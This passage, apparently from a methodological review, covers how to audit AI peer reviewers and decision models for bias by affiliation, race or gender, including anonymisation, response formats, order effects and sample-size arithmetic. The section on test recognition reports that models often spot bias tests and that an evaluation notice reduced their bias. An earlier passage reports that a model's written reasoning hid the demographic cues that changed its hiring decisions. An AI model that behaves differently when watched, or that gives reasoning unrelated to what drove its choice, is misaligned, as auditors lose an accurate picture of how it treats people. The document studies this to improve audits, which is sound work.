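Without the references, a reviewer cannot judge whether a paper deals fairly with earlier research. A model might also excuse missing sources in a paper from MIT and criticise them in one from an unknown college, in which case removing the references would create part of the gap between the two reviews.

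Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each paper to hide the author's style while keeping the content. This lowered Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors only from 35 to 31 percent. The same treatment worked much better on private referee reports, lowering the rate from 41 to 16 percent. A paper's methods and results are probably strong clues to who wrote it, and a rewrite that preserves the content has to keep them.

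More targeted rewriting may do better. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a language model explain how it identified who wrote news articles, then used the explanation to guide the rewriting. They report that this made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. It may work less well for research papers, for the reason just given.

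Any rewrite can introduce errors, and it replaces human prose with AI prose, which current models can detect. In a separate test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose as AI-written in 81 percent of texts in which an AI had written or edited a person's ideas. Rewriting also removes differences in writing style between groups of authors, which some auditors may want to keep.

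Synthetic papers have no real author to recognise. Pataranutaporn and colleagues generated 120 of them with six models to see how AI reviewers rate machine-written work. The papers averaged about 1,400 words, compared with about 12,300 for the whole sample. GPT-4o-mini rated them above human papers from unranked journals, while most of the models rated them level with or slightly below papers from the lowest-ranked quarter of the ranked journals. An audit that used such papers could therefore get a different starting score from each model for reasons unrelated to the author's name.

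Today's models can write longer and better papers than models from early 2025 could, but they are also good at recognising AI text. Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose in 96.5 percent of fully AI-written documents. An audit that uses synthetic papers might therefore measure how a model treats a Harvard professor and a Bridgewater State professor when both appear to have submitted machine-written papers, rather than how it treats them when they wrote their own.

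Another option is to choose papers by authors unfamiliar to the model. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to rate its familiarity with each author from the name alone. It identified 38 of the 101 papers with at least one author it had rated as reasonably familiar, and 3 of the 17 with none. The difference was clearer for journal referee reports, where it named 29 percent of the familiar referees and 2.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones. This approach leaves the text unchanged, but it excludes most work by prominent researchers, so the results would apply mainly to papers by lesser-known authors.

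For most audits, this seems a better starting point than heavy editing. The auditor would still need to run the recognition check on each paper. If an edit is unavoidable, the auditor could run some papers with and without it to see whether it changes the gap.

### Blinding as a remedy for bias

If a model scores papers differently because of the author line, the obvious fix is to delete that line. Howell and colleagues recommend this and point out that it is easier to enforce on a model than on a person. A human referee may have heard the author present the work and can look up the title. A model without web access has only the text it is given, and an editor can check that text for names and affiliations before the review. They expect deletion to be more reliable than telling the model to be fair, because earlier studies found that such instructions produce superficial or unstable improvements.

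Deleting the author line removes the direct effect of a printed name, but the model can still infer who wrote the paper from the rest of the text, especially if the author has published a lot. With the invented numbers above, a well-known author whom the model recognises would keep the 1-point advantage under blind review. An unknown author at Bridgewater State would no longer lose a point, because the model couldn't identify the university. The difference between them would fall from 2 points to 1.

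This happens in practice only if models use their guesses about authorship when they review, which neither Desai and colleagues nor Gloire and Mitra tested. Both teams asked the models to identify the author, but a model assessing a proof may never make such a guess. An audit could test this by comparing blind scores for well-known authors' papers before and after editing that effectively disguises authorship, with papers by unknown authors as a control for the effect of the editing itself.

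Web search makes blinding harder to enforce. The AI reviewers at AAAI-26 used it in some stages. Search helps a reviewer check whether a result is new, so switching it off would protect the author's identity but make the review worse. A compromise would be to remove the manuscript's preprint and pages that mention it from the search results, although a model could still find the author's earlier papers on the same topic.

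Blinding also requires control over what the model receives, which a single-blind journal loses when a referee uploads the original file to a chatbot.

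## How the question is asked, and whether the model notices the test

An auditor can ask an AI reviewer for written comments, a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of several papers, and the choice affects which differences in treatment the audit can detect. Some formats also make the bias test obvious, and a model that recognises the test may answer more carefully than it would for a real submission.

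### What each format can reveal or hide

A score can show a small change in a model's assessment only if the model uses enough of the scale. Macharla Vasu and colleagues asked models for a whole-number score from 1 to 10. When they compared the same accepted paper under a stronger and a weaker institution, Ministral 8B gave both versions the same score 94 percent of the time. But its expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each, differed between the two versions in 95 percent of the comparisons.

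A related problem is that Alharbi's two models scored weak and strong papers almost the same. Human referees gave his weakest group of papers an average of 3.4 and his strongest 6.8, while the models, given only the text, averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group. A reviewer that barely separates rejected papers from accepted ones may not respond much to anything, so its lack of response to affiliation is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems.

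A yes-or-no decision matters more to authors than a score, but bias can change it only for papers near the borderline. When GPT-4o-mini acted as editor for Howell and colleagues, a low-prestige affiliation lowered its quality scores by about 1 percent but changed the rate of rejection without review by only 0.02 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. That rate was almost exactly 10 percent across ten papers, which suggests that the model rejected one paper nearly every time and the others almost never, and that hardly any decision was close enough for the affiliation to change it.

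A model asked to rank papers draws distinctions that it would not draw when scoring them. *From Replication to Redesign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o mini gave most ICLR 2024 papers a 6 or a 7 when it rated them one at a time. Papers selected by those ratings averaged 11.4 citations, compared with 8.6 for a random selection. When the model instead chose the better paper in each of a very large number of pairs, the papers selected from those comparisons averaged 20.0 citations, about the same as the conference's own selections (19.4).

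A drawback of ranking is that a tiny change in score can move a candidate several places. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested software that ranks résumés by their similarity to a job description. One of the study's ranking measures gave a borderline warning even for the neutral baseline.

Written comments can show how a model uses an affiliation. One review in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' audit called it "a good sign" that the authors were from Carnegie Mellon. In other reviews, the model guessed that a paper from a little-known institution was the author's first and rated it slightly more generously. But a model can also respond to a cue without mentioning it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's hiring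 decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either. Auditors therefore have to compare outcomes, not just read the reviews.

### A reversal in charitable aid

The question's format may even change the direction of a gap. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess invented requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, using names to signal race and gender. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, they gave Asian claimants 0.05 points more than White claimants, and Black claimants 0.09 points more. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White claimants and treated Black and White claimants about equally. These effects are small, but an auditor's conclusion about Asian claimants would have depended on which format they used.

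Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests were identical except for names that signalled different races, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. He then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different situation, and paired every race with each situation equally often. The median model split the money equally only 2 percent of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121.

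Lukk concludes that obvious comparisons understate bias, but some of the increase he found with disguised requests could be noise. He averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so chance differences in either direction count as bias, and the amounts vary much more when the claimants' situations differ. To measure the noise, an auditor needs disguised requests in which all the names come from the same group.

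### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, included such requests when they tested whether Lukk's reversal extends to hiring, lending and medical triage. Theirs is the most thorough test of response format so far, though it did not cover peer review. In each area, they put each of 12 profiles under 40 names, so that all groups had the same qualifications. They sent 40,726 requests, including those for several follow-up experiments, to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3.

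The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions on them, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. Some sets repeated one profile under names that signalled different races. Others repeated one profile with a different hobby or neighbourhood each time, under names from a single group. The disguised and placebo sets used four profiles of differing quality, with names that signalled different races in the disguised sets and names from a single group in the placebo sets.

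Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and White job candidates differed between rating and ranking. It differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, which covered four pairs of groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men) across three areas and three formats. Because this many tests will usually produce some false alarms, they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each, and none of the 36 differences was statistically significant after it.

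The table gives the hiring results for Black candidates relative to White ones. Positive numbers favour Black candidates.

| Format | Gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
| Yes-or-no shortlisting | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking of four, disguised | +0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original requests on their five models. Both effects were in the same direction as his, but both intervals included zero, so it's unclear whether the reversal depends on something in the charitable-aid materials or was partly chance. Their ranking instructions also allowed ties, which they describe as a departure from earlier side-by-side audits, so the result doesn't show what a model does when it has to rank equal candidates without ties.

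### How much a null result rules out

An audit can find no gap because there is none, or because it could not have detected one. One way to check is to add a known difference to the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. They recovered an added difference of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For added differences of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were close, at 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals included zero, so the check worked only for differences larger than the ones in dispute.

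The researchers planted these differences in the rankings, so the check tests the statistical analysis but not whether the models noticed the names. They acknowledge that the models may have picked up on some names only weakly, which would also produce small gaps.

A planted cue in the manuscript tests the whole process. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, had six AI reviewers rate 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, and varied only the statement in which authors disclose their use of AI. All six gave the same papers lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said that the authors had used no AI. An audit of affiliation could include a similarly extreme cue, such as a note that a journal had retracted the author's previous paper for fraud. If that cue didn't change the scores, finding no difference between Harvard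 and Bridgewater State would be little evidence that the reviewer ignores affiliation.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a gap of a given size. The auditor sets a margin in advance, and the test succeeds if the 90 percent interval for the gap lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's effects as their margins: 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. Their original 150 disguised hiring sets gave too imprecise an estimate for the ranking test, so they added 600 more. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions with a standard error of 0.027, which puts the far end of the interval at

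0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052 positions.

This is inside the margin, so a hiring gap as large as Lukk's is unlikely in these five models. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to add the extra sets after seeing the first estimate. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a gap of 0.067.

The bound for hiring ratings was 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090. Black applicants also received higher ratings in lending, by 0.045 points. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their results fit a small, consistent advantage in ratings, which seems a fairer reading than no effect.

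The question's format affects how tight such a bound can be. Young and Matthews' audit of pain treatment ruled out any difference in rated pain larger than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. For the yes-or-no question of whether to give a strong opioid, their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

### Order effects and uneven samples

Side-by-side formats add an order effect that single requests don't have. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic gap in the rankings. The interval for the difference between the two effects included zero, so order may not matter more than demographics, but it is large enough to distort an audit that doesn't control for it. Vohra and Ravikiran controlled for it by placing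 each race in each position equally often.

Order also affects judgements of research. *Tampered ML* (2026) reports that models choosing between an original research design and an altered one often picked the original in one order but not in the other. In such cases, Claude Opus 4.6's explanation for its correct choice identified the methodological flaw 92 percent of the time, so it could identify the flaw and still choose wrongly when the order changed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions and sets of documents, found strong position bias in small models and almost none in models that reasoned at length first. An audit that compares manuscripts should still rotate the order, since this takes little effort.

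An uneven sample can also create a false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring ratings, candidates with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names 3.43. Their schedule, rather than the new wording, caused this gap by pairing Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 against 3.39 under the original wording. The gap disappeared when they compared the names on the same applications. An auditor who can't test every combination of manuscript and author should show each manuscript equally often under each cue.

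### Whether models recognise the test

Test recognition means that a model identifies a request as a test for bias. To measure it, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. In the forced-choice version, the model picked from five answers: routine processing, a test of decision quality, a test of fairness or demographic bias, the generation of synthetic data, or "cannot determine". In the open version, the model answered in its own words, and a keyword rule classified the answer. The table shows how often the models called each kind of request a fairness or bias test, and how often they had tied all the candidates.

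| Request | All tied | Forced choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One profile, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| One profile, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised: different profiles and races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo: different profiles, one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |
| Single application | n/a | 10% to 96%, depending on the model | 0% |

The two questions produce very different results for the disguised sets because the forced choice offers an answer that the models rarely give unprompted. When offered that option, the models labeled 74 percent of the placebo sets as fairness tests, even though those sets contained no demographic contrast. The open question can miss cases where a model detects a possible test without mentioning it. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the open rate as a lower bound and the forced-choice rate as an upper bound. Both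 rates are based on how a model describes a request afterwards, which may differ from what influenced its original answer.

The ties are harder to interpret. A model may tie identical applications because they deserve the same rank, or because it recognises a test and gives the safe answer. To tell which, an auditor would need identical applications that don't look like a test. But four copies of one résumé look like a test whichever names are used, so both explanations are always possible.

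Lukk had reason to suspect that the models he tested were cautious about race and gender in particular. They split the money equally when only the names differed, but almost never when only the cause of the claimant's need differed, even though both differences were equally obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran's hobby sets weaken that argument. The models tied on hobbies too, and a hobby is as irrelevant to hiring as race is, whereas the cause of a person's need is arguably relevant to a charity. Lukk also allows that equal treatment may be the correct answer, or that the models may have learned to give it for anything resembling the bias tests in their training data.

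There is some direct evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a task about donations, then repeated the experiment with a note at the start of each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The note made almost all the models more likely to mention being tested, and it greatly reduced the bias. The experiment doesn't show how often models recognise a test without being told, and the bias was not about author identity. But it means that an audit that is obviously a test could underestimate affiliation or gender bias.

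A side-by-side test shows a model identical texts together, which correspondence studies take care not to do with employers. In those studies, an employer sees either one application from a matched pair, among many from real applicants, or several applications that differ in content.

### One manuscript per request

A single manuscript per request is closer to what an employer sees, and it also matches peer review, where a referee normally receives one paper at a time. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) notes that most automated methods score papers individually. No request shows the model the same paper under two names, and in Vohra and Ravikiran's study the models' responses never identified a single application as a fairness test without prompting.

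That rate may not hold for manuscripts, where an implausible author line can reveal the test. An auditor should therefore ask the model the open question about the actual review requests. If the auditor also uses the forced choice, the blind version of each manuscript can serve as the placebo. If a model calls 40 percent of named versions and 38 percent of blind versions fairness tests, it is probably responding to the question, because the blind versions name no author whom it could treat unfairly.

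Asking the model about one paper at a time leaves out the competition between papers. As Howell and colleagues point out, their model had no queue of submissions and no limit on how many it could accept. An editor who can publish only one of two good papers may give more weight to the author's university than a referee who scores each paper separately. To test this, an auditor could show the model several manuscripts, change the author line on one of them and rotate their order.

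An audit needs to use the same manuscripts in every condition. In Zhang and colleagues' pairwise system, 37.2 percent of the top ICLR 2024 selections came from ten institutions, compared with 26.7 percent of the human selections, although the prompt had no author line. A comparison of real papers under their real authors' names could therefore show a large institutional gap that the printed affiliation did not cause.

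### Instructions to be fair

The simplest remedy for a gap would be to tell the model to ignore the author's identity. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions in hiring, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was close to zero. They then added the name, location and culture of a real company. When the company was Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions, despite the instructions. The gap in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points.

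Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for that test. Every prompt contained a fairness instruction, so the experiment shows that gaps can persist despite one, but it didn't measure how large they would have been without it.

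These results bear on peer review because review prompts also tend to include context and tell the model to be selective. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their models to be "extremely selective and critical". Neither they nor Howell and colleagues tested a fairness instruction, so its effect on manuscript scores is unknown. An auditor could measure it by running every manuscript and author line with and without the instruction, using the full prompt the journal would use.

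Karvonen and Marks got more consistent results by changing the model itself. They identified patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, then moved them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every setting. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

### From a bare prompt to a review system

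Most audits send a model one prompt and record one answer, while a deployed system may read the paper in stages, use tools and revise its own draft. Some of these differences seem to matter little. Vohra and Ravikiran had the models submit their decisions through software commands instead of text, as an automated system would, and again found no clear racial gap in hiring.

Whether the model reasons before answering may matter more. When Leysen and colleagues asked only for a rating, four of their five language models typically did no reasoning before answering. When asked to write a review first, Claude Haiku 5.5 typically produced about 2,100 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated their hiring ratings with reasoning switched on for two models, and the advantage for Black candidates fell from 0.075 to 0.009. The intervals overlap widely, so the drop could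 be due to chance. Still, the results of an audit that asks only for a rating may not apply to a system that writes a full review first.

In Howell and colleagues' audit, the reviewer prompts included abstracts of recent papers, but the editor prompts did not. A low-prestige affiliation lowered scores by about 0.6 percent with the reviewer prompts and 1.0 percent with the editor prompts. The model's assigned role also differed between the two, so either the abstracts or the role could explain the difference.

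Adding another stage doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. Alharbi gave a model acting as editor the full manuscript and two reviews, and asked it to accept or reject the paper. The model agreed with the conference's decision 60.6 percent of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. If affiliation had affected the reviewers' scores, an editor like this might well have passed the effect on.

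Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared three complete review systems with a simple prompt, using six models. They tested whether the reviews tracked signs of quality, such as citations and acceptance, and whether the systems caught planted errors. The best combination, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, picked the better of two papers 83 percent of the time. Neither test varied the author, but an auditor could do so by running the same papers through each system under different author lines.

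## Estimating the gap from repeated reviews

An audit produces thousands of scores, from which the auditor estimates the gap and its margin of error. Estimating the gap takes only simple arithmetic. The margin of error is harder to calculate because it depends on the number of papers as well as the number of reviews.

### Comparing each manuscript with itself

For each manuscript, the auditor averages the scores under cue a, averages the scores under cue b, and subtracts the second average from the first. Call this difference *d*. The estimated gap *D* is the average of *d* over all *N* manuscripts:

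*D* = (sum of the *d*s) / *N*.

Suppose three papers average 8.1, 5.0 and 6.4 with a Harvard affiliation, and 7.9, 5.0 and 6.3 with a Bridgewater State one. The differences are 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so their average, *D*, is 0.1 points. The papers' scores are up to about three points apart, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because the auditor compares each paper only with itself.

A regression with manuscript fixed effects gives the same answer:

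score = manuscript constant + *β* × cue + error,

where cue is 1 for a and 0 for b. Each manuscript has its own constant, which absorbs everything about the paper that stays the same under both cues. If every manuscript has the same number of reviews under each cue, *β* equals *D* exactly. If the numbers are uneven, the regression gives more weight to manuscripts with many reviews under both cues, while *D* weights all manuscripts equally. The regression is more convenient when an audit varies several cues at once.

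Review counts are sometimes uneven. When Leysen and colleagues tested how AI reviewers respond to statements about AI use, Google's safety filter blocked every Gemini 4 Argon review of three papers because of an image in the PDF. Losing a paper under every cue does little harm. But if a model refused more often under one cue than the other, the remaining reviews would be a biased sample, so auditors should report missing reviews separately for each cue.

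### How often a reviewer repeats its own score

In a study published in October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland measured how consistently AI reviewers score the same paper. According to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), they had several models review 200 papers from the 2025 and 2026 ICLR conferences ten times each, changing nothing between runs, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, giving all ten reviews the same score for 56.5 percent of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30 percent. Most of the variation was small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5 to 100 percent of papers, depending on the model.

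Ten identical scores is a demanding standard. If each paper's scores vary between only two values, the 56.5 percent figure implies that two runs of GPT-6 Sol would give different scores to 10 to 22 percent of papers. The lower figure applies if every paper's score is equally likely to change, and the higher one if some papers always get the same score and the rest are equally likely to get either value.

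Leysen and colleagues directly compared pairs of reviews that the same reviewer gave the same paper. The two reviews disagreed on 5 percent of papers for Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, and on 6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 when it was asked only for a rating. In the other settings, they disagreed on 10 to 38 percent of papers.

To calculate the margin of error, the auditor needs to express this variation as *s*, the standard deviation of ratings across repeated reviews of the same manuscript under the same cue. The average squared difference between two independent reviews is 2*s*². Ratings in Leysen and colleagues' study moved in steps of two points, so if a fraction *q* of pairs differ by one step and the rest agree, the average squared difference is 4*q* and *s* = √(2*q*). Disagreement on 6 percent of papers gives an *s* of about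 0.35, and disagreement on 38 percent about 0.87.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, estimated *s* directly by having six models review ten papers ten times each, scoring them from 1 to 10. *s* was about 0.5 for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL, 0.85 for GLM 4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A reviewer that gives almost every paper the same score will have a low *s*, but its scores will also hide most gaps. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty recent models review ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's 1-to-4 scale. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave a 2 to 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample.

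Guo's results also show that repeats should all come from one version of a model. When he ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 a second time, each switched only one paper between rejection and acceptance. But on 183 randomly drawn submissions, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower than Opus 4.6's. If an auditor ran all the Harvard reviews first and the provider updated the model before the Bridgewater State ones, the update could look like a very large affiliation gap. Running the cues in random order prevents this.

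### More papers or more repeats

The variance of the estimated gap has two parts. The first comes from noise in each review. Averaging *R* independent reviews reduces the variance of this noise from *s*² to *s*²/*R*. Each *d* is the difference between two such averages with independent errors, so their variances add, and the noise in *d* has variance 2*s*²/*R*.

The second part is the manuscript-specific gap, meaning the part of the gap that differs from one manuscript to another. A model might favour Harvard by 0.3 points on one paper and by nothing on the next. Let *t* be the standard deviation of the true gap across manuscripts. Even if the auditor knew each manuscript's gap exactly, the *d*s would still vary, with variance *t*². Adding the two parts and averaging over *N* independently chosen manuscripts gives

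variance of *D* = (*t*² + 2*s*²/*R*) / *N*.

The standard error is the square root of this. More repeats reduce only the second term in the brackets, while more manuscripts reduce both.

The table shows three ways to spend 2,000 reviews, with *s* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.15.

| Papers | Reviews per cue for each paper | Variance from differences between papers | Variance from noise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
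| 10 | 100 | 0.00225 | 0.00072 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00023 | 0.00072 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.00072 | 0.027 |

The noise contributes the same amount in every row because it depends only on the total number of reviews. With 10 papers, most of the variance comes from the choice of papers, and even an unlimited number of reviews would leave a standard error of 0.15/√10, or 0.047.

An audit has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap 2.8 times its standard error. That gap is 0.15 points with 10 papers (slightly more, because 10 papers give a poor estimate of *t*) and 0.09 with 100. Leysen and colleagues averaged two reviews per version of each of 150 papers, which takes 600 reviews for one comparison. With the same *s* and *t*, that design has a standard error of 0.050, slightly smaller than with 2,000 reviews of 10 papers. Alharbi's affiliation audit also used many papers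 and few repeats, with three reviews per condition for each of 165 manuscripts.

One review per cue gives the smallest standard error for the average, but then the auditor can't tell manuscript-specific gaps from noise. With at least two, the auditor can estimate *s* from the repeats and then calculate

*t*² = variance of the *d*s − 2*s*²/*R*.

Skipping the subtraction makes the gaps look more varied than they are. In the 100-paper design, the observed *d*s would have a standard deviation of about 0.31, twice the true 0.15.

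In practice, preparing a paper costs more than generating a review, because someone has to remove the real author's name and check whether the model still recognises the work. If preparing a manuscript costs *m* and a review costs *c*, the most efficient number of repeats per cue is (*s*/*t*) × √(*m*/*c*). Leysen and colleagues paid an average of 5.8 cents per review. At that price, with *s* and *t* as above, the most efficient number would be 4 × √100 = 40 if each manuscript cost $5.80 to prepare.

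### The same text under different filenames

The formula depends on *t*, which few studies report. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much a gap can vary from one text to another. The models in that study rated writing quality instead of reviewing research, so its figures may not apply to peer review. But the study is otherwise designed like an audit with many repeats and very few texts.

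Popov used four texts he had written himself and never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer on Cournot competition (an economic model of rival firms) and an extract from a popular book. He gave each text six filenames. One was "Document", and the others added "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Three models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, in random order and in separate conversations, for a total of 10,944 scores. The scores ranged from 0 to 10, to one decimal place.

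The table shows how much higher each text scored when it came from Chen than when it came from Sergey.

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess overview | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

On average, Gemini 4 Argon gave nearly the same scores under the two names. But it scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher when the answer was attributed to Chen, and the book extract 0.35 points lower. The standard errors of these gaps are 0.04 and 0.03, so noise can't explain them. Other labels also raised the score of one text and lowered that of another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival model's, but the book extract 0.56 points lower.

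Popov reports a standard error of 0.016 for Gemini's average gap of −0.05, which makes the gap clearly different from zero. That standard error covers only the noise in the scores. He chose 152 repeats with a formula that included *s* but not *t*, and four texts were too few for him to allow reliably for differences between texts. His result therefore applies only to those four texts. Treating them as a sample of all texts means calculating the standard error from the spread of the four gaps in the table. That gives 0.12, almost eight times as large, and a 95 percent interval from −0.44 to +0.34, which more repeats would hardly narrow.

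A second study used many more texts. Popov had three models write 90 texts from 30 briefs, added the labels "v2" and "from Catherine", and collected 12 scores for each combination of text, label and judge. He used the brief as the unit of analysis because three texts on the same subject aren't independent. All three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower with a language model's name than with a person's. This effect was consistent across texts, appearing for all 30 briefs with two of the judges and for 26 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

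After subtracting the noise, Popov also split the variation in scores due to labels into a part that was constant across texts and a part that depended on the text. The table gives the share that was constant across texts, with 95 percent intervals.

| Model | Four human-written texts | 90 AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51 to 95) | 64% (59 to 70) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10 to 88) | 18% (13 to 26) |
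| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53 to 92) | 63% (58 to 69) |

The intervals for the four texts are very wide, but the second study produced similar shares with much more precision. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than four-fifths of the variation depended on the text, so an average gap describes that model poorly.

We can estimate *t* roughly from these results. In the first study, the text-dependent part of a label's effect had a standard deviation of 0.06 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.09 for Gemini 4 Argon. A gap is the difference between two labels' effects, so if their text-dependent parts are independent, *t* is √2 times as large, or about 0.08, 0.31 and 0.13. The worked example's value of 0.15 is within this range. With Sonnet's 0.31, the standard error for 2,000 reviews of 10 papers would rise from 0.054 to 0.10.

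The gap may also depend on how the text reaches the model. Popov's main experiment sent the filename and text together in the prompt, through a service called OpenRouter. In that setup, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the exam answer 3.56 with no label and 4.25 with Claude's name on it. When he ran Sonnet through Anthropic's own software, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58 with the text in the prompt, and 4.77 and 4.49 with an uploaded file. He tried this with only one text and one model, but the result is a reason to test a reviewer through the route a journal would use.

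### Names and universities are samples too

An auditor who compares Harvard and Stanford with two less prestigious universities usually wants to know about prestige in general. The four universities are then a sample, just as the papers are. Suppose each university has its own effect on the score, and these effects have standard deviation *v* around the average for universities of similar prestige. With *K* universities at each level, they add

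2*v*²/*K*

to the variance of the gap. If *v* is 0.1 points and *K* is 2, this alone gives a standard error of 0.1, which neither more papers nor more reviews can reduce. With 20 universities at each level it would be about 0.03.

The same formula applies to names in a gender comparison, with *K* as the number of names per gender. If names also vary by 0.1 points, the standard error is 0.14 with one name per gender and 0.03 with 20. Popov's experiment used one Chen and one Sergey, so it can't show how the models treat Chinese names in general. In a comparison of universities, the names' effects cancel out if every name appears equally often at every university.

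Statistical software usually handles this through clustering. By default, a regression treats every review as independent evidence. Clustered standard errors allow for correlated errors among reviews in the same group, so the precision depends mainly on the number of groups.

Howell and colleagues' audit of GPT-4o-mini had 10 papers, 4 universities and 80,000 named reviews for each prompt, half of them of papers attributed to the prestigious universities. For a model with *s* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.15, the same design would give a standard error for the prestige gap of 0.004 if all the reviews were treated as independent, and 0.048, about 11 times as much, if they were clustered by paper. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for GPT-4o-mini, which scored papers out of 100.

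With only ten clusters, the usual formula for clustered standard errors tends to give values that are too small. A simple alternative is to calculate one *d* per paper and run a t-test on the ten values, which widens the 95 percent interval from 1.96 to 2.26 standard errors on each side. Another is a sign-flip test. If the cue has no effect, each paper's gap is as likely to be positive as negative, so the auditor calculates the average gap for all 1,024 combinations of signs and checks how extreme the observed average is among them. With ten papers, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.002, so the test can still detect a consistent gap.

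Four universities are too few for either method. Howell and colleagues matched them by state into two pairs, which gives only two gaps to generalise from. If these were 0.10 and 0.06 points, the average would be 0.08 with a standard error of 0.02, but the t-test interval would extend 12.7 standard errors on each side, from −0.17 to +0.33. The sign-flip test has only four combinations, so it can't produce a p-value below 0.5.

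An auditor with this design should therefore cluster by paper and limit the claim to the four universities. To make a claim about prestige in general, the auditor needs more universities and should either cluster by both paper and university or fit a model with separate random effects for papers, universities and names.

### Expected scores and win rates

Suppose that under cue a a model would give a paper a 7 with probability 0.80 and an 8 with probability 0.20. The expected score weights each by its probability:

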